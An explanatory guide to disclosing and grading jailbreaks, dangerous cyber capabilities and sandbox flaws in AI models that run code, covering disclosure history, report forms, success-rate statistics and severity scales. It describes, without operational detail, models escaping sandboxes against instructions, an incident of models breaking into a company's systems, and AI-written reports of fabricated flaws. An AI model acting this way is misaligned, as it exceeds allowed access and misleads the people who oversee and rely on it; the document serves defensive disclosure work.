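# Reporting and patching dangerous capabilities in general-purpose AI models that can run code

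## What can go wrong in a model that runs code, and which parts can be patched

General-purpose AI models handle many kinds of task, from summarising a document to writing software. Many can now also run the code they write, and the most capable can find unknown flaws in other people's programs and use them to break into protected systems. When somebody discovers such an ability, or a way around the safeguards on it, they have to confirm the discovery and tell the right people, and whoever controls the model has to decide what to change. Most of this procedure comes from software security, which has spent almost four decades working out how to handle flaws in ordinary programs. Whether it works well or badly for an AI system depends mainly on which part of the system has the problem.

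### How a model comes to run code

A language model produces text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted to yield useful continuations of the input text. Separate software performs actions the weights cannot, such as opening a file or contacting a server. The builder of an application gives the model a list of tools, such as one that runs commands on a computer or one that fetches web pages, with a name and a description of the accepted inputs for each. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and inputs. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

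Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its documentation for Claude models, describes tool use as a loop that repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. A model repairing a program can therefore run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again, many times over, without a person stepping in, and a model attacking a server works through the same loop.

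The protections depend on where the model's commands run. Some run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic runs these in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps a model's code from affecting anything outside it. The sandbox has no internet access, so the model cannot download software packages. Far more often, the customer's software carries out the commands, and the protections are whatever the customer has set up.

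Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shows how uneven that protection can be. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that users choose which files and network addresses the model's shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) may touch, and that the operating system enforces the choice. But this sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so blocking sandboxed commands from a file doesn't block the file-reading tool from it. Anthropic warns that some helper programs run with the user's full access. This behaviour is documented and isn't in itself a fault, but anyone who sees a model read a forbidden file has to work out which of several barriers should have stopped it before they can write a useful report.

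### Four kinds of finding

People call almost any problem with an AI model a "vulnerability", but it helps to separate four kinds because they need different repairs.

The most familiar problem is a flaw in the software around the model. Suppose a sandbox permits connections only to a short list of web addresses, but checks the address before a redirect and not after. A command can then reach servers that the list should have blocked. Any program in that sandbox could do the same, so the flaw does not depend on the model's capabilities. This is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

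A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help with cyberattacks. It also cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

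A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause serious harm, whether or not its developer allows it. For example, a tester might, with the owner's permission, give the source code of a widely used mail server to a model whose safeguards are off. The model finds a zero-day, which is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. This involves no jailbreak, because the tester didn't have to trick the model into bypassing a safeguard. Jailbreaks and capabilities are easy to confuse because a jailbreak gives access to capabilities, but it is only as serious as the capabilities it gives access to. A jailbroken model that attempts an exploit but is too weak to write one doesn't help an attacker much.

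An incident is an event in which a model has already caused harm or gained access it should not have had. For example, in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A single incident may involve a model's skill at intrusion, a jailbreak that unlocks it and a hole in a sandbox, and repairing the hole fixes only one of the three. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting form that tries to sort such cases at the start. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the answers determine which further questions the reporter sees. The form accepts any "flaw", which the paper defines to include violations of safety policies as well as security policies. The paper has no separate term for a dangerous capability. The closest is "hazard", a set of conditions that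 may lead to an incident. That is a reasonable category for it, although a capability may violate no policy and may be exactly what the developer trained the model to have.

### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the ideal course. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or group that makes the product. The vendor checks the report, acknowledges it, and tells the finder how and when it expects to release a patch. Both agree to publish on the same day, and until then the flaw is under embargo. The finder may test the patch before its release. Shortly before publication, they exchange drafts of their advisories, the public notices that describe the flaw and explain how to get the fix.

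Disclosure often runs into problems. The vendor may stop answering, several vendors may share the flaw, or the reporter and the vendor may disagree about whether it is serious. A neutral coordinator, such as CERT/CC, can then take in reports, alert every affected party and arrange the timing of publication.

The embargo exists because announcing a flaw before a remedy is available helps attackers more than users. But CERT/CC points out that involving more parties and waiting longer make a leak more likely, and someone else could also find the flaw in the meantime. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner.

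Once the flaw is public, a record of it goes onto the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) List under its own number. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software that exposed the memory of affected systems, is CVE-2014-0160. The number is only a shared name, used so that vendors, newspapers and scanning tools all refer to the same flaw.

Assessors usually measure the severity of a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rating it on a fixed set of metrics that yield a score from 0 to 10. In the current version, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score covers only a flaw's innate characteristics. Other metrics, which the database does not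 supply, cover whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much a particular organisation depends on the affected system. When a vendor withholds the details of a flaw, assessors assume the worst, so a flaw can score 10 even if the public knows nothing about it.

The numbering and scoring system is also under strain. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. The agency analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any previous year, but still could not clear its backlog. Since April 2026 it has prioritised the most important flaws and has stopped routinely adding its own score when the submitting organisation has provided one.

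The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers only some of the problems in an AI model. As NIST reports it, the definition requires an impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that a vulnerability must expose information, let someone alter it, or put a system out of action. A hole in a sandbox clearly qualifies. A jailbreak that yields advice on building a weapon is harder to fit, because it doesn't expose anyone's data or interrupt a service. A capability is even harder to fit, because it may not be a defect in the product.

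### From the Morris worm to bug bounties

The institutions date from November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, crippled the early internet. It exploited four vulnerabilities and congested the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM. Two scientists at the US defence research agency DARPA led the response and recommended a standing team. The Computer Emergency Response Team started work at Carnegie Mellon on 14 November, and DARPA (1988) announced it the following month. Its coordination centre, CERT/CC, has handled disclosures ever since, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*.

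A common naming scheme for vulnerabilities came later. The CVE Program's *History* says the list launched publicly in September 1999 with 321 entries. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* says that more than 400 organisations in 40 countries were producing records by the programme's 25th anniversary.

Deciding when to publish flaws caused more trouble than naming them. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* traces a long quarrel between people who wanted every detail published immediately and people who thought that publication helped attackers. Deadlines offered a compromise. In 2000 a researcher known as "rain forest puppy" circulated a policy that gave vendors five working days to reply to a report. That October, Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first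 report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active exploitation. Vendors got time to work on a patch but could no longer delay publication indefinitely. Microsoft adopted the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in 2010, and an international standard followed in 2014.

In 1995 the browser company Netscape offered $1,000 for "severe" security flaws in a test version of its software, and decided itself which flaws counted as severe, according to the Associated Press' *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. This was an early bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* credits Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, with popularising the idea nine years later, at $500 a flaw; rewards in public programmes have since reached six figures. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how a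 few large platforms, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, now organise much of the trade. Like Netscape, AI developers themselves grade the jailbreaks that outsiders send them.

### The layers of a deployed system

An AI product has several layers, and a report is most useful to the person who can change the layer at fault. Besides the sandbox and its permissions, a product usually has a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the application places before the user's words. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests or outputs and block those they flag as harmful. The lowest layer is the model's weights. A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the developer or a contracted cloud company controls, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

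The times in the table are rough. They assume that somebody has already confirmed the finding and regards it as urgent.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Does the change reach every user? | Does it remove the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and tools | The developer, on its own servers; elsewhere the tool's maker or the customer | Hours to days | Yes on the developer's servers; elsewhere only those who update | Yes, if the flaw lies in this software; a capability remains |
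| Permissions | The user or an administrator | Minutes | No, unless the maker changes the default for everyone | No; it limits what the model's commands can touch |
| System prompt | Whoever builds the application | Minutes to hours | Only users of that application | No; it makes the behaviour harder to reach, and a jailbreak may get past it |
| Classifiers | Usually the developer of a hosted model | Hours to days for an adjustment, longer for a new classifier | Everyone whose requests pass through them | No; they make the behaviour harder to reach |
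| Hosted weights | The developer | Weeks or more to retrain and test; hours to withdraw the model | Yes, once the developer retires the old version | Sometimes in part; complete removal is hard to establish |
| Released weights | Anyone, for their own copy; the developer can only publish a new version | Weeks or more for a new version | No; existing copies stay as they are | No, and holders can strip out safeguards |

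A repair resembles an ordinary software patch only in the sandbox and tools. There is disagreement about how quickly the safeguards above the weights can be fixed. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, writing that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are partly compatible, since blocking a known class may well be quick even though new ones keep appearing. A single study found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which suggests that the supply is large.

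### Why a capability is harder to patch

If a sandbox fails to check redirects, a programmer can find the lines responsible, add the missing check and confirm that the old route no longer works. The fault can be patched without affecting the rest of the program because it is identifiable and separate from the software's purpose.

A model's ability to break into a mail server is spread through its weights, so developers can't patch it by changing a few lines of code. The ability also draws on skills with many other uses, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing where a programmer's assumption fails, and learning from error messages. Developers train these skills deliberately. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, including the one for shell commands, so that the model would call them more reliably and recover better from mistakes.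 This makes the model a better programming assistant but also, other things being equal, more persistent at breaking into systems. Further training can teach a model to refuse or can weaken a particular skill, but it may also damage related skills. Testing afterwards gives only limited reassurance, because the ability may remain even if the testers' prompts don't elicit it.

Some people would also want the model to keep this ability. Somebody who maintains a mail server wants to find its flaws before an attacker does, and both search for them in the same way. Even a working exploit has a legitimate use, since it proves to a doubtful vendor that the flaw is real. Security researchers knew about this problem long before language models. In 2002 David Litchfield demonstrated an exploit for Microsoft's database software at a security conference. According to Duo, he later realised that his code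 might have been a template for the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 victims within minutes, and he came to question the value of publishing such samples.

For a hosted model, much of the practical argument is about who may use the skill, for what, and under what checks. A developer can tighten those conditions after a bad report, or withdraw the model. A government can also step in. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Once the weights are public, each person with a copy sets the conditions for using that copy.

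## Confirming a finding and writing the report

Before contacting anyone, a finder has to establish what the model did, how often it does it, and which layer of the system allowed it. Software maintainers have grown wary of reports that skip this work. Daniel Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) debunks an AI-written report about curl, the widely installed data-transfer program that he maintains. The faulty function, the crash and the debugger session were all made up. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test exposed the mistake. According to Stenberg, AI-written reports have since become much better, but each one still takes hours or days to assess.

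A model's account of its own actions needs the same caution. Its output may describe an escape from its sandbox that never happened, so the evidence has to come from the logs of the machines involved.

### Stopping and keeping records

A finder should stop at the first sign that the model has reached a real system. The sign might be an unfamiliar address in the network log, a password that nobody planted, or data that look like a real customer's. Stopping means cutting the sandbox's network connection and leaving everything else as it is. Logging in to the other machine to check whether the access is genuine would be a second intrusion, this one by a person, and could put the finder in legal trouble. OpenAI's bounty rules set a similar limit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, any account a researcher uses as a victim must be a test account the researcher owns.

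The finder then copies the logs before anything overwrites them: the whole conversation, every command with its output, the sandbox's network records and, if possible, a disk image.

A report needs more than the model's name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues, during the work on FLARE-AI, that they need to know the model's version, how the finder accessed it, and where the finder is located, since laws differ between countries. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, an API or other companies' products. The finder should also note the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, and any settings that affect the model's effort or the randomness of its answers.

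Exact times matter more than for ordinary software because the developer of a hosted model can change it without showing users a new version number, and the behaviour may then disappear. A time and a session identifier let the developer find its own record of the run. The finder should also count attempts and successes from the start, because the number of failures is hard to remember afterwards.

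### Checking that the result is real

The next step is to repeat the run in a freshly built, isolated environment, with a decoy machine in place of any real target. Many findings can't be reproduced at this step, for mundane reasons. For example, the finder may have left a port open, or clicked "allow" on a permission request and forgotten about it.

Trying the same action without the model also helps. If a short script gets out of the sandbox by the same route, the flaw is in the sandbox. If the script can't get out, the finder has probably misunderstood what happened. For a supposed zero-day, the finder runs the exploit against a clean copy of the software and searches public records for the flaw, since repeating a published exploit is much weaker evidence of a dangerous capability than discovering a new one.

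The next step is to check whether the flaw transfers, meaning whether other models do the same thing. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. Running the same test on an older version and on one or two other companies' models, where their terms allow it, shows whether more than one developer needs to know. The finder doesn't have to test every model. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, can alert other developers if it reasonably believes that a security flaw may transfer.

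### Counting successes

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same task can end differently each time. In a long run, an early difference, such as which file the model opens first, can change the rest of the run. One way machine-learning flaws differ from software bugs, according to Cattell and Ghosh (2024), is that a claim about a model has to be statistically valid.

Suppose a model leaves its sandbox in 7 of 50 runs. The observed rate is 14%, but another 50 runs might easily give 4 escapes or 11. The finder should therefore report an interval as well. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well with small counts. For an observed rate p, n runs, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

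(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.14 and n = 50, this comes to 16.6% plus or minus 9.6 points, or roughly 7% to 26%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The same observed rate over 200 runs (28 escapes) would narrow the range to between 10% and 19%. If there are no escapes in 50 runs, the range is 0% to 7%, so this result doesn't show that the model never escapes.

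The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so each one should start in a new session with the sandbox restored to its original state. The finder also has to fix the task, settings and definition of success before counting, and leave out the run that led to the discovery, because the set-up was chosen on the basis of that run.

Agreeing on what counts as a success can be hard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where attendees looked for flaws in OLMo, an openly released language model, and had to support their reports with statistical evidence. The panel judging the reports had to adjust its criteria during the event.

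A low success rate can still be serious. At 14% per attempt, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Reward programmes still need some threshold. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of text that hijacks another user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This helps exclude flukes, but an attacker who plants such text where thousands of agents will read it can succeed with a much lower success rate.

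### The standard flaw report

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard report that would make findings easier to submit, reproduce and sort. Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper sets out its main fields:

- **System.** This identifies what the finder tested. For a model that runs code, the entry should cover the tools and the sandbox as well as the model.
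- **Timestamps.** These place the finding in the system's history, which is especially useful if the developer has changed the model since.
- **Description and reproduction.** The finder explains the flaw and how to make it happen again. A stranger should be able to follow the steps without guessing at a setting.
- **Policies violated.** A sandbox escape may break a promise in the product's documentation. A dangerous capability may break no policy at all, and the finder should then say so instead of stretching a rule to fit.
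- **Tags.** These help the recipient decide what to deal with first. They are no substitute for a proper assessment of severity.
- **Frequency.** For flaws in a model's outputs, the paper recommends statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

The form completes some fields automatically on submission and leaves others optional.

The paper also proposes that developers run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules in good faith. It proposes a new Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone affected and set the period before publication. Longpre says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that people otherwise either email a flaw quietly to the developer and never hear of it again, or post it on social media. A better reporting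 form addresses only part of that problem, because a developer can still ignore a complete report.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, turns the standard report into a website with an eight-step form. Reporters answer the two opening questions about harm and bad intent, and also state whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Other reports fall into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.

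In consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires only six fields and offers up to 30. The required fields cover an identifier for the reporter, the system, the kind of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Steps to reproduce the flaw and statistics on its frequency are optional. Leaving them out may be fine for an ordinary user who got a strange answer, but a finder reporting a dangerous capability should include them.

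Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little consistency:

| Feature | Finding among the 12 systems |
|---|---|
| Length of form | From 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems |
| Anonymous reports | 3 allow them |
| Coordination with other organisations | 8 have a process for it |
| Route to public disclosure | 9 have one |
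| Whether the flaw is already public, or soon will be | Only CERT/CC and Google ask |
| Model details | Most ask only for the model's name, or leave version and access route to free text |

The omission of publication plans is strange, since recipients told the researchers this information was critical for deciding what to handle first.

At the end, the reporter can download the report without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from a list that the site preselects. The file is machine-readable, so recipients can load it into their own systems. The paper describes a list of dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. However, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, call the working service a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

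One way to report a finding is through VINCE, the online system in which CERT/CC coordinated disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers. But SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 and hosts it itself. Anyone reporting this way should ask for confirmation that the report arrived.

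There is little evidence of uptake so far. The launch post gives no count of reports filed, and the paper leaves the project's effect on reporting rates and response times to future research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage. It is already useful as a checklist, even for a finder who reports the result another way.

### A sample report

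This report is fictional, and so are the developer and its programming assistant, Larch Code. The finder asked the assistant to repair a program and told it to stay inside its sandbox. A file needed for the repair was on a second machine, a decoy that the finder also owned.

| Field | First message | Held for a secure channel |
|---|---|---|
| System | Larch Code 4.2, desktop version | Build number, settings, system prompt, tools and permissions |
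| Time | 3 to 5 November 2026 | Start time and session identifier of every run |
| Description | The model's commands left the sandbox and opened a file on a second machine. I own both machines, and the logs show no contact with anyone else's. | The route out of the sandbox |
| Instructions | I had told the model to stay inside. | The full text of the task |
| Frequency | 7 of 50 fresh runs (14%, 95% interval 7% to 26%) | Logs of all 50 runs, including the 43 without an escape |
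| Cause | A short script gets out the same way with no model running, so I believe the sandbox has a flaw. | The script |
| Transfer | Version 4.1 stayed inside in all 50 runs. I have not tested other companies' models. | Logs of those runs |
| Policy | Your documentation says the sandbox blocks network connections. | The passage, with the date I read it |
| Publication | I have told nobody else and would like to agree a date with you. | My draft article |
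| Request | Please give me a named contact and an encrypted channel by 13 November. | Nothing further |

The first message should give the developer's staff enough detail to judge the urgency without showing a stranger how to repeat the escape, because it may pass through a shared inbox or a contractor's ticketing system before it reaches an engineer. This also applies to a report sent to several organisations through FLARE-AI.

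The sample contains two findings: a hole in the sandbox, and a model that sometimes ignores an instruction to stay inside it. The developer has to deal with each one separately.

Some evaluators don't share everything, even over the secure channel. Transluce aims to give developers representative examples they can reproduce, but it may withhold some of the attack prompts. Testing the developer's fix on the withheld prompts will show whether it blocks only the ones the developer has seen.

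### Common faults

It is easy to leave out the model's version or name the wrong one. The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system, but its description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The report also rates the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" without giving a count.

Another mistake is to present one lucky run as a success rate. A finder who tries thirty prompts, succeeds with the last and writes that the attack "works" has shown only that it worked once. Even one success in a single planned run is compatible with a true success rate of only 3%.

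Reports also confuse a capability with a tendency. If the finder orders a model to break out and it does so once, under proper checks, that is enough to show that it can. But a single success is almost no evidence of how often the model would break out during ordinary work. To estimate that, the finder has to measure how often it happens on ordinary tasks, and a low rate doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The distinction affects the response because a developer might train away the tendency without removing the capability.

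Finally, some finders paste the harmful output in full, which leaves a working exploit or weapon instructions in every mailbox the message passes through. A description and a short redacted excerpt are enough at first. The finder can add a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the complete file, to prove later that the file existed and has not changed. A redacted report may still go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the developer now called SpaceXAI a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

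## Grading how serious the finding is

After a developer reproduces a reported result, someone has to decide how urgent it is. Rating a jailbreak too low leaves attackers with a useful tool, while rating it too high may lead the developer to block a lot of legitimate work or a government to restrict a model without good reason. For ordinary software flaws, this assessment usually starts with a CVSS score. Jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities have no settled equivalent, although several proposals have appeared since June 2026.

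### Why CVSS does not fit

A CVSS base score combines how hard a flaw is for an attacker to use with how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. If an assessor rates all the damage as "none", the score is 0, however easy the attack. A jailbreak therefore fits CVSS as badly as it fits the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, because any damage comes later, on a machine that the assessor can't name. The current version of CVSS includes ratings for harm to other systems, but a jailbreak could contribute to an attack on almost anything, so the assessor has no particular system to rate.

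CVSS also doesn't account for what attackers could already do, which mostly determines how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that gets a model to repeat an attack from a textbook breaks the developer's rules but doesn't help an attacker much.

Even for software, CVSS has a mixed record. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision method called SSVC. The newsletter also cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and a jailbreak scale could easily have the same shortcoming.

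### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) outlined the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 30 June, and a fuller draft followed within days. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest cyber model for defence. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it does not apply to a jailbreak that yields advice on chemical weapons.

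Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners, public exploit kits or other available models do as well | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
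| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on expertise in security, while ease of weaponisation depends on skill with language models. A jailbreak that speeds up professional attackers scores higher for capability gain than one that helps only novices. The error rate also affects this score. If a jailbroken model writes twenty supposed exploits and only an expert could pick out the one that works, Anthropic would lower the score because the attacker still has to supply the judgement.

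The assessor first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0 ("informational"), however broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection (inserting database commands through an input such as a web form), taken from common tutorials, is CJS-0.

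Adding scores for such different things has a rationale if each point multiplies the seriousness by a fixed amount. Suppose each point means "three times worse". A jailbreak that is three times as useful to an attacker, on three times as many targets, is then nine times as serious and scores two points higher. This is the same as adding logarithms. Zero gain needs its own rule because multiplying by zero gives zero, while a sum would still include the points from the other three axes. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and its draft includes no measurements to show that a point on one axis is worth a point on another.

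The level that comes out of the sum is a floor. Assessors may raise it but never lower it. Anthropic lists three possible grounds, and allows for others:

- A single output is grave enough to demand a response, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- No repair is possible in the near term.
- The jailbreak combines with other unrepaired findings into something materially worse.

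The rule against lowering a grade protects less than it appears to, because the developer also assigns the scores that go into the sum. A developer that wants a low grade can decide that the gain is zero, which ends the scoring. It also has a motive, since a repair takes staff time and usually means blocking more harmless requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies already contest the severity of reports and set the timetable for repairs on their own. Resilient Cyber sees the same credibility problem as when software vendors maintain their own scoring systems, and would prefer that an independent organization maintain the scale. Its first choice is OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities, called AIVSS. Techzine states its complaint in the title of its article, *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write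 the frontier AI rulebook*.

Still, it is hard to keep developers out of the grading, because they can run the model without its safeguards to see what a better jailbreak might reach, and they have the usage records that show whether anybody else has tried the technique. But outsiders can check much of the capability gain. If a finder gives the same task to several other available models and includes the results in the report, the developer will find it much harder to defend an unjustified score of zero for capability gain.

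### A baseline that moves

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging component Log4j, to show how a jailbreak's grade depends on when it happens. The flaw became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model into finding it then, when (the example assumes) no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be graded CJS-0 because it adds nothing: the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it disputed the seriousness of Amazon's report on Fable 5.

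The Log4Shell example is convincing partly because defenders gained a patch after 2021, as well as attackers gaining tools for finding the vulnerability. When a second company releases a model that can find zero-days, attackers gain a tool but mail servers are no safer. The score for jailbreaking the first company's model still falls. If several models reach that level within a few months, each new jailbreak could score close to zero while attackers as a group become far better equipped.

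It is also hard to decide which tools count as already available to an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a test of four leading models under identical conditions. The testers got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. If a jailbroken rival counts as an available tool, the least protected of the comparable models lowers the grades of findings in all the others. If it doesn't count, the scale overstates what an attacker gains from a finding, since a real attacker would spend the $300 to jailbreak the rival. Counting jailbroken rivals is reasonable for a developer sorting its own reports, but the resulting grades are a poor guide to whether the industry as a whole has a problem.

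0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, describes an older scale from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how flexible it is across subjects, and how dangerous the outputs are. Working on five companies' models raises a jailbreak's score on this scale but may lower its grade on the CJS scale, because the attacker had other models to choose from.

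### The CNAS axes, and one finding graded twice

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published its own proposal a few days before Anthropic's. It is meant for governments. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) has four axes:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one domain, or across several domains.
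- **Depth:** whether it works in a single exchange, over a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is, from minor or already available capabilities up to severe harms otherwise out of reach.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from one sophisticated team to anybody who can copy a published prompt.

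CNAS wants a standing government process to make these judgements. Responses would range from patching a single jailbreak to cutting off public access, with broader fixes to the safeguards and identity checks for users in between. The government could also help protect the systems that an unlocked capability puts at risk.

An example shows where the two schemes differ. Suppose a finder jailbreaks Larch Code, the fictional programming assistant in the sample report. The assistant works unattended for six hours on the finder's own copy of a popular mail server, finds a zero-day and writes a working exploit. No other available model can do this. The technique works on several makers' mail servers but on no other software, and each attack takes two days of skilled prompting to set up. The finder spent three months developing the technique and has told only the developer.

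| Fact | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| A zero-day and exploit beyond other models | Capability gain: 4 | Unlocks: top |
| Works only on mail servers | Breadth: low | Universality: one domain at most |
| Runs unattended for six hours | Raises ease of weaponisation | Depth: top |
| Two days of skilled prompting | Lowers ease of weaponisation | Diffusion: low |
| Three months' work, kept confidential | Discoverability: 0 | Diffusion: low |
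| Result | One total, not far above the 4 for capability gain | Two axes at the top, two near the bottom, no total |

The CJS total does not show how extreme this finding is. A jailbreak with 4 for gain and nothing elsewhere gets the same total as one with a single point on every axis, yet most people would worry much more about the first. Anthropic expects narrow harmful jailbreaks to be low to moderate in severity because they limit the attacker. That is often true, but an attacker limited to a mail server still has a large target. The Larch Code case meets one of the grounds for raising a grade, since the model has produced a new critical flaw in widely used software. The final grade therefore depends on an assessor noticing this and using their discretion.

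Rating a finding separately on the four CNAS axes keeps extreme values visible, but officials must decide how to respond to a mixed result, such as two high ratings and two low ones. CNAS says higher risk warrants a stronger and swifter response but gives no rule for mixed results. A single level is probably more useful to a developer with forty open reports, though a minister deciding whether to restrict a model would do better to see all four ratings.

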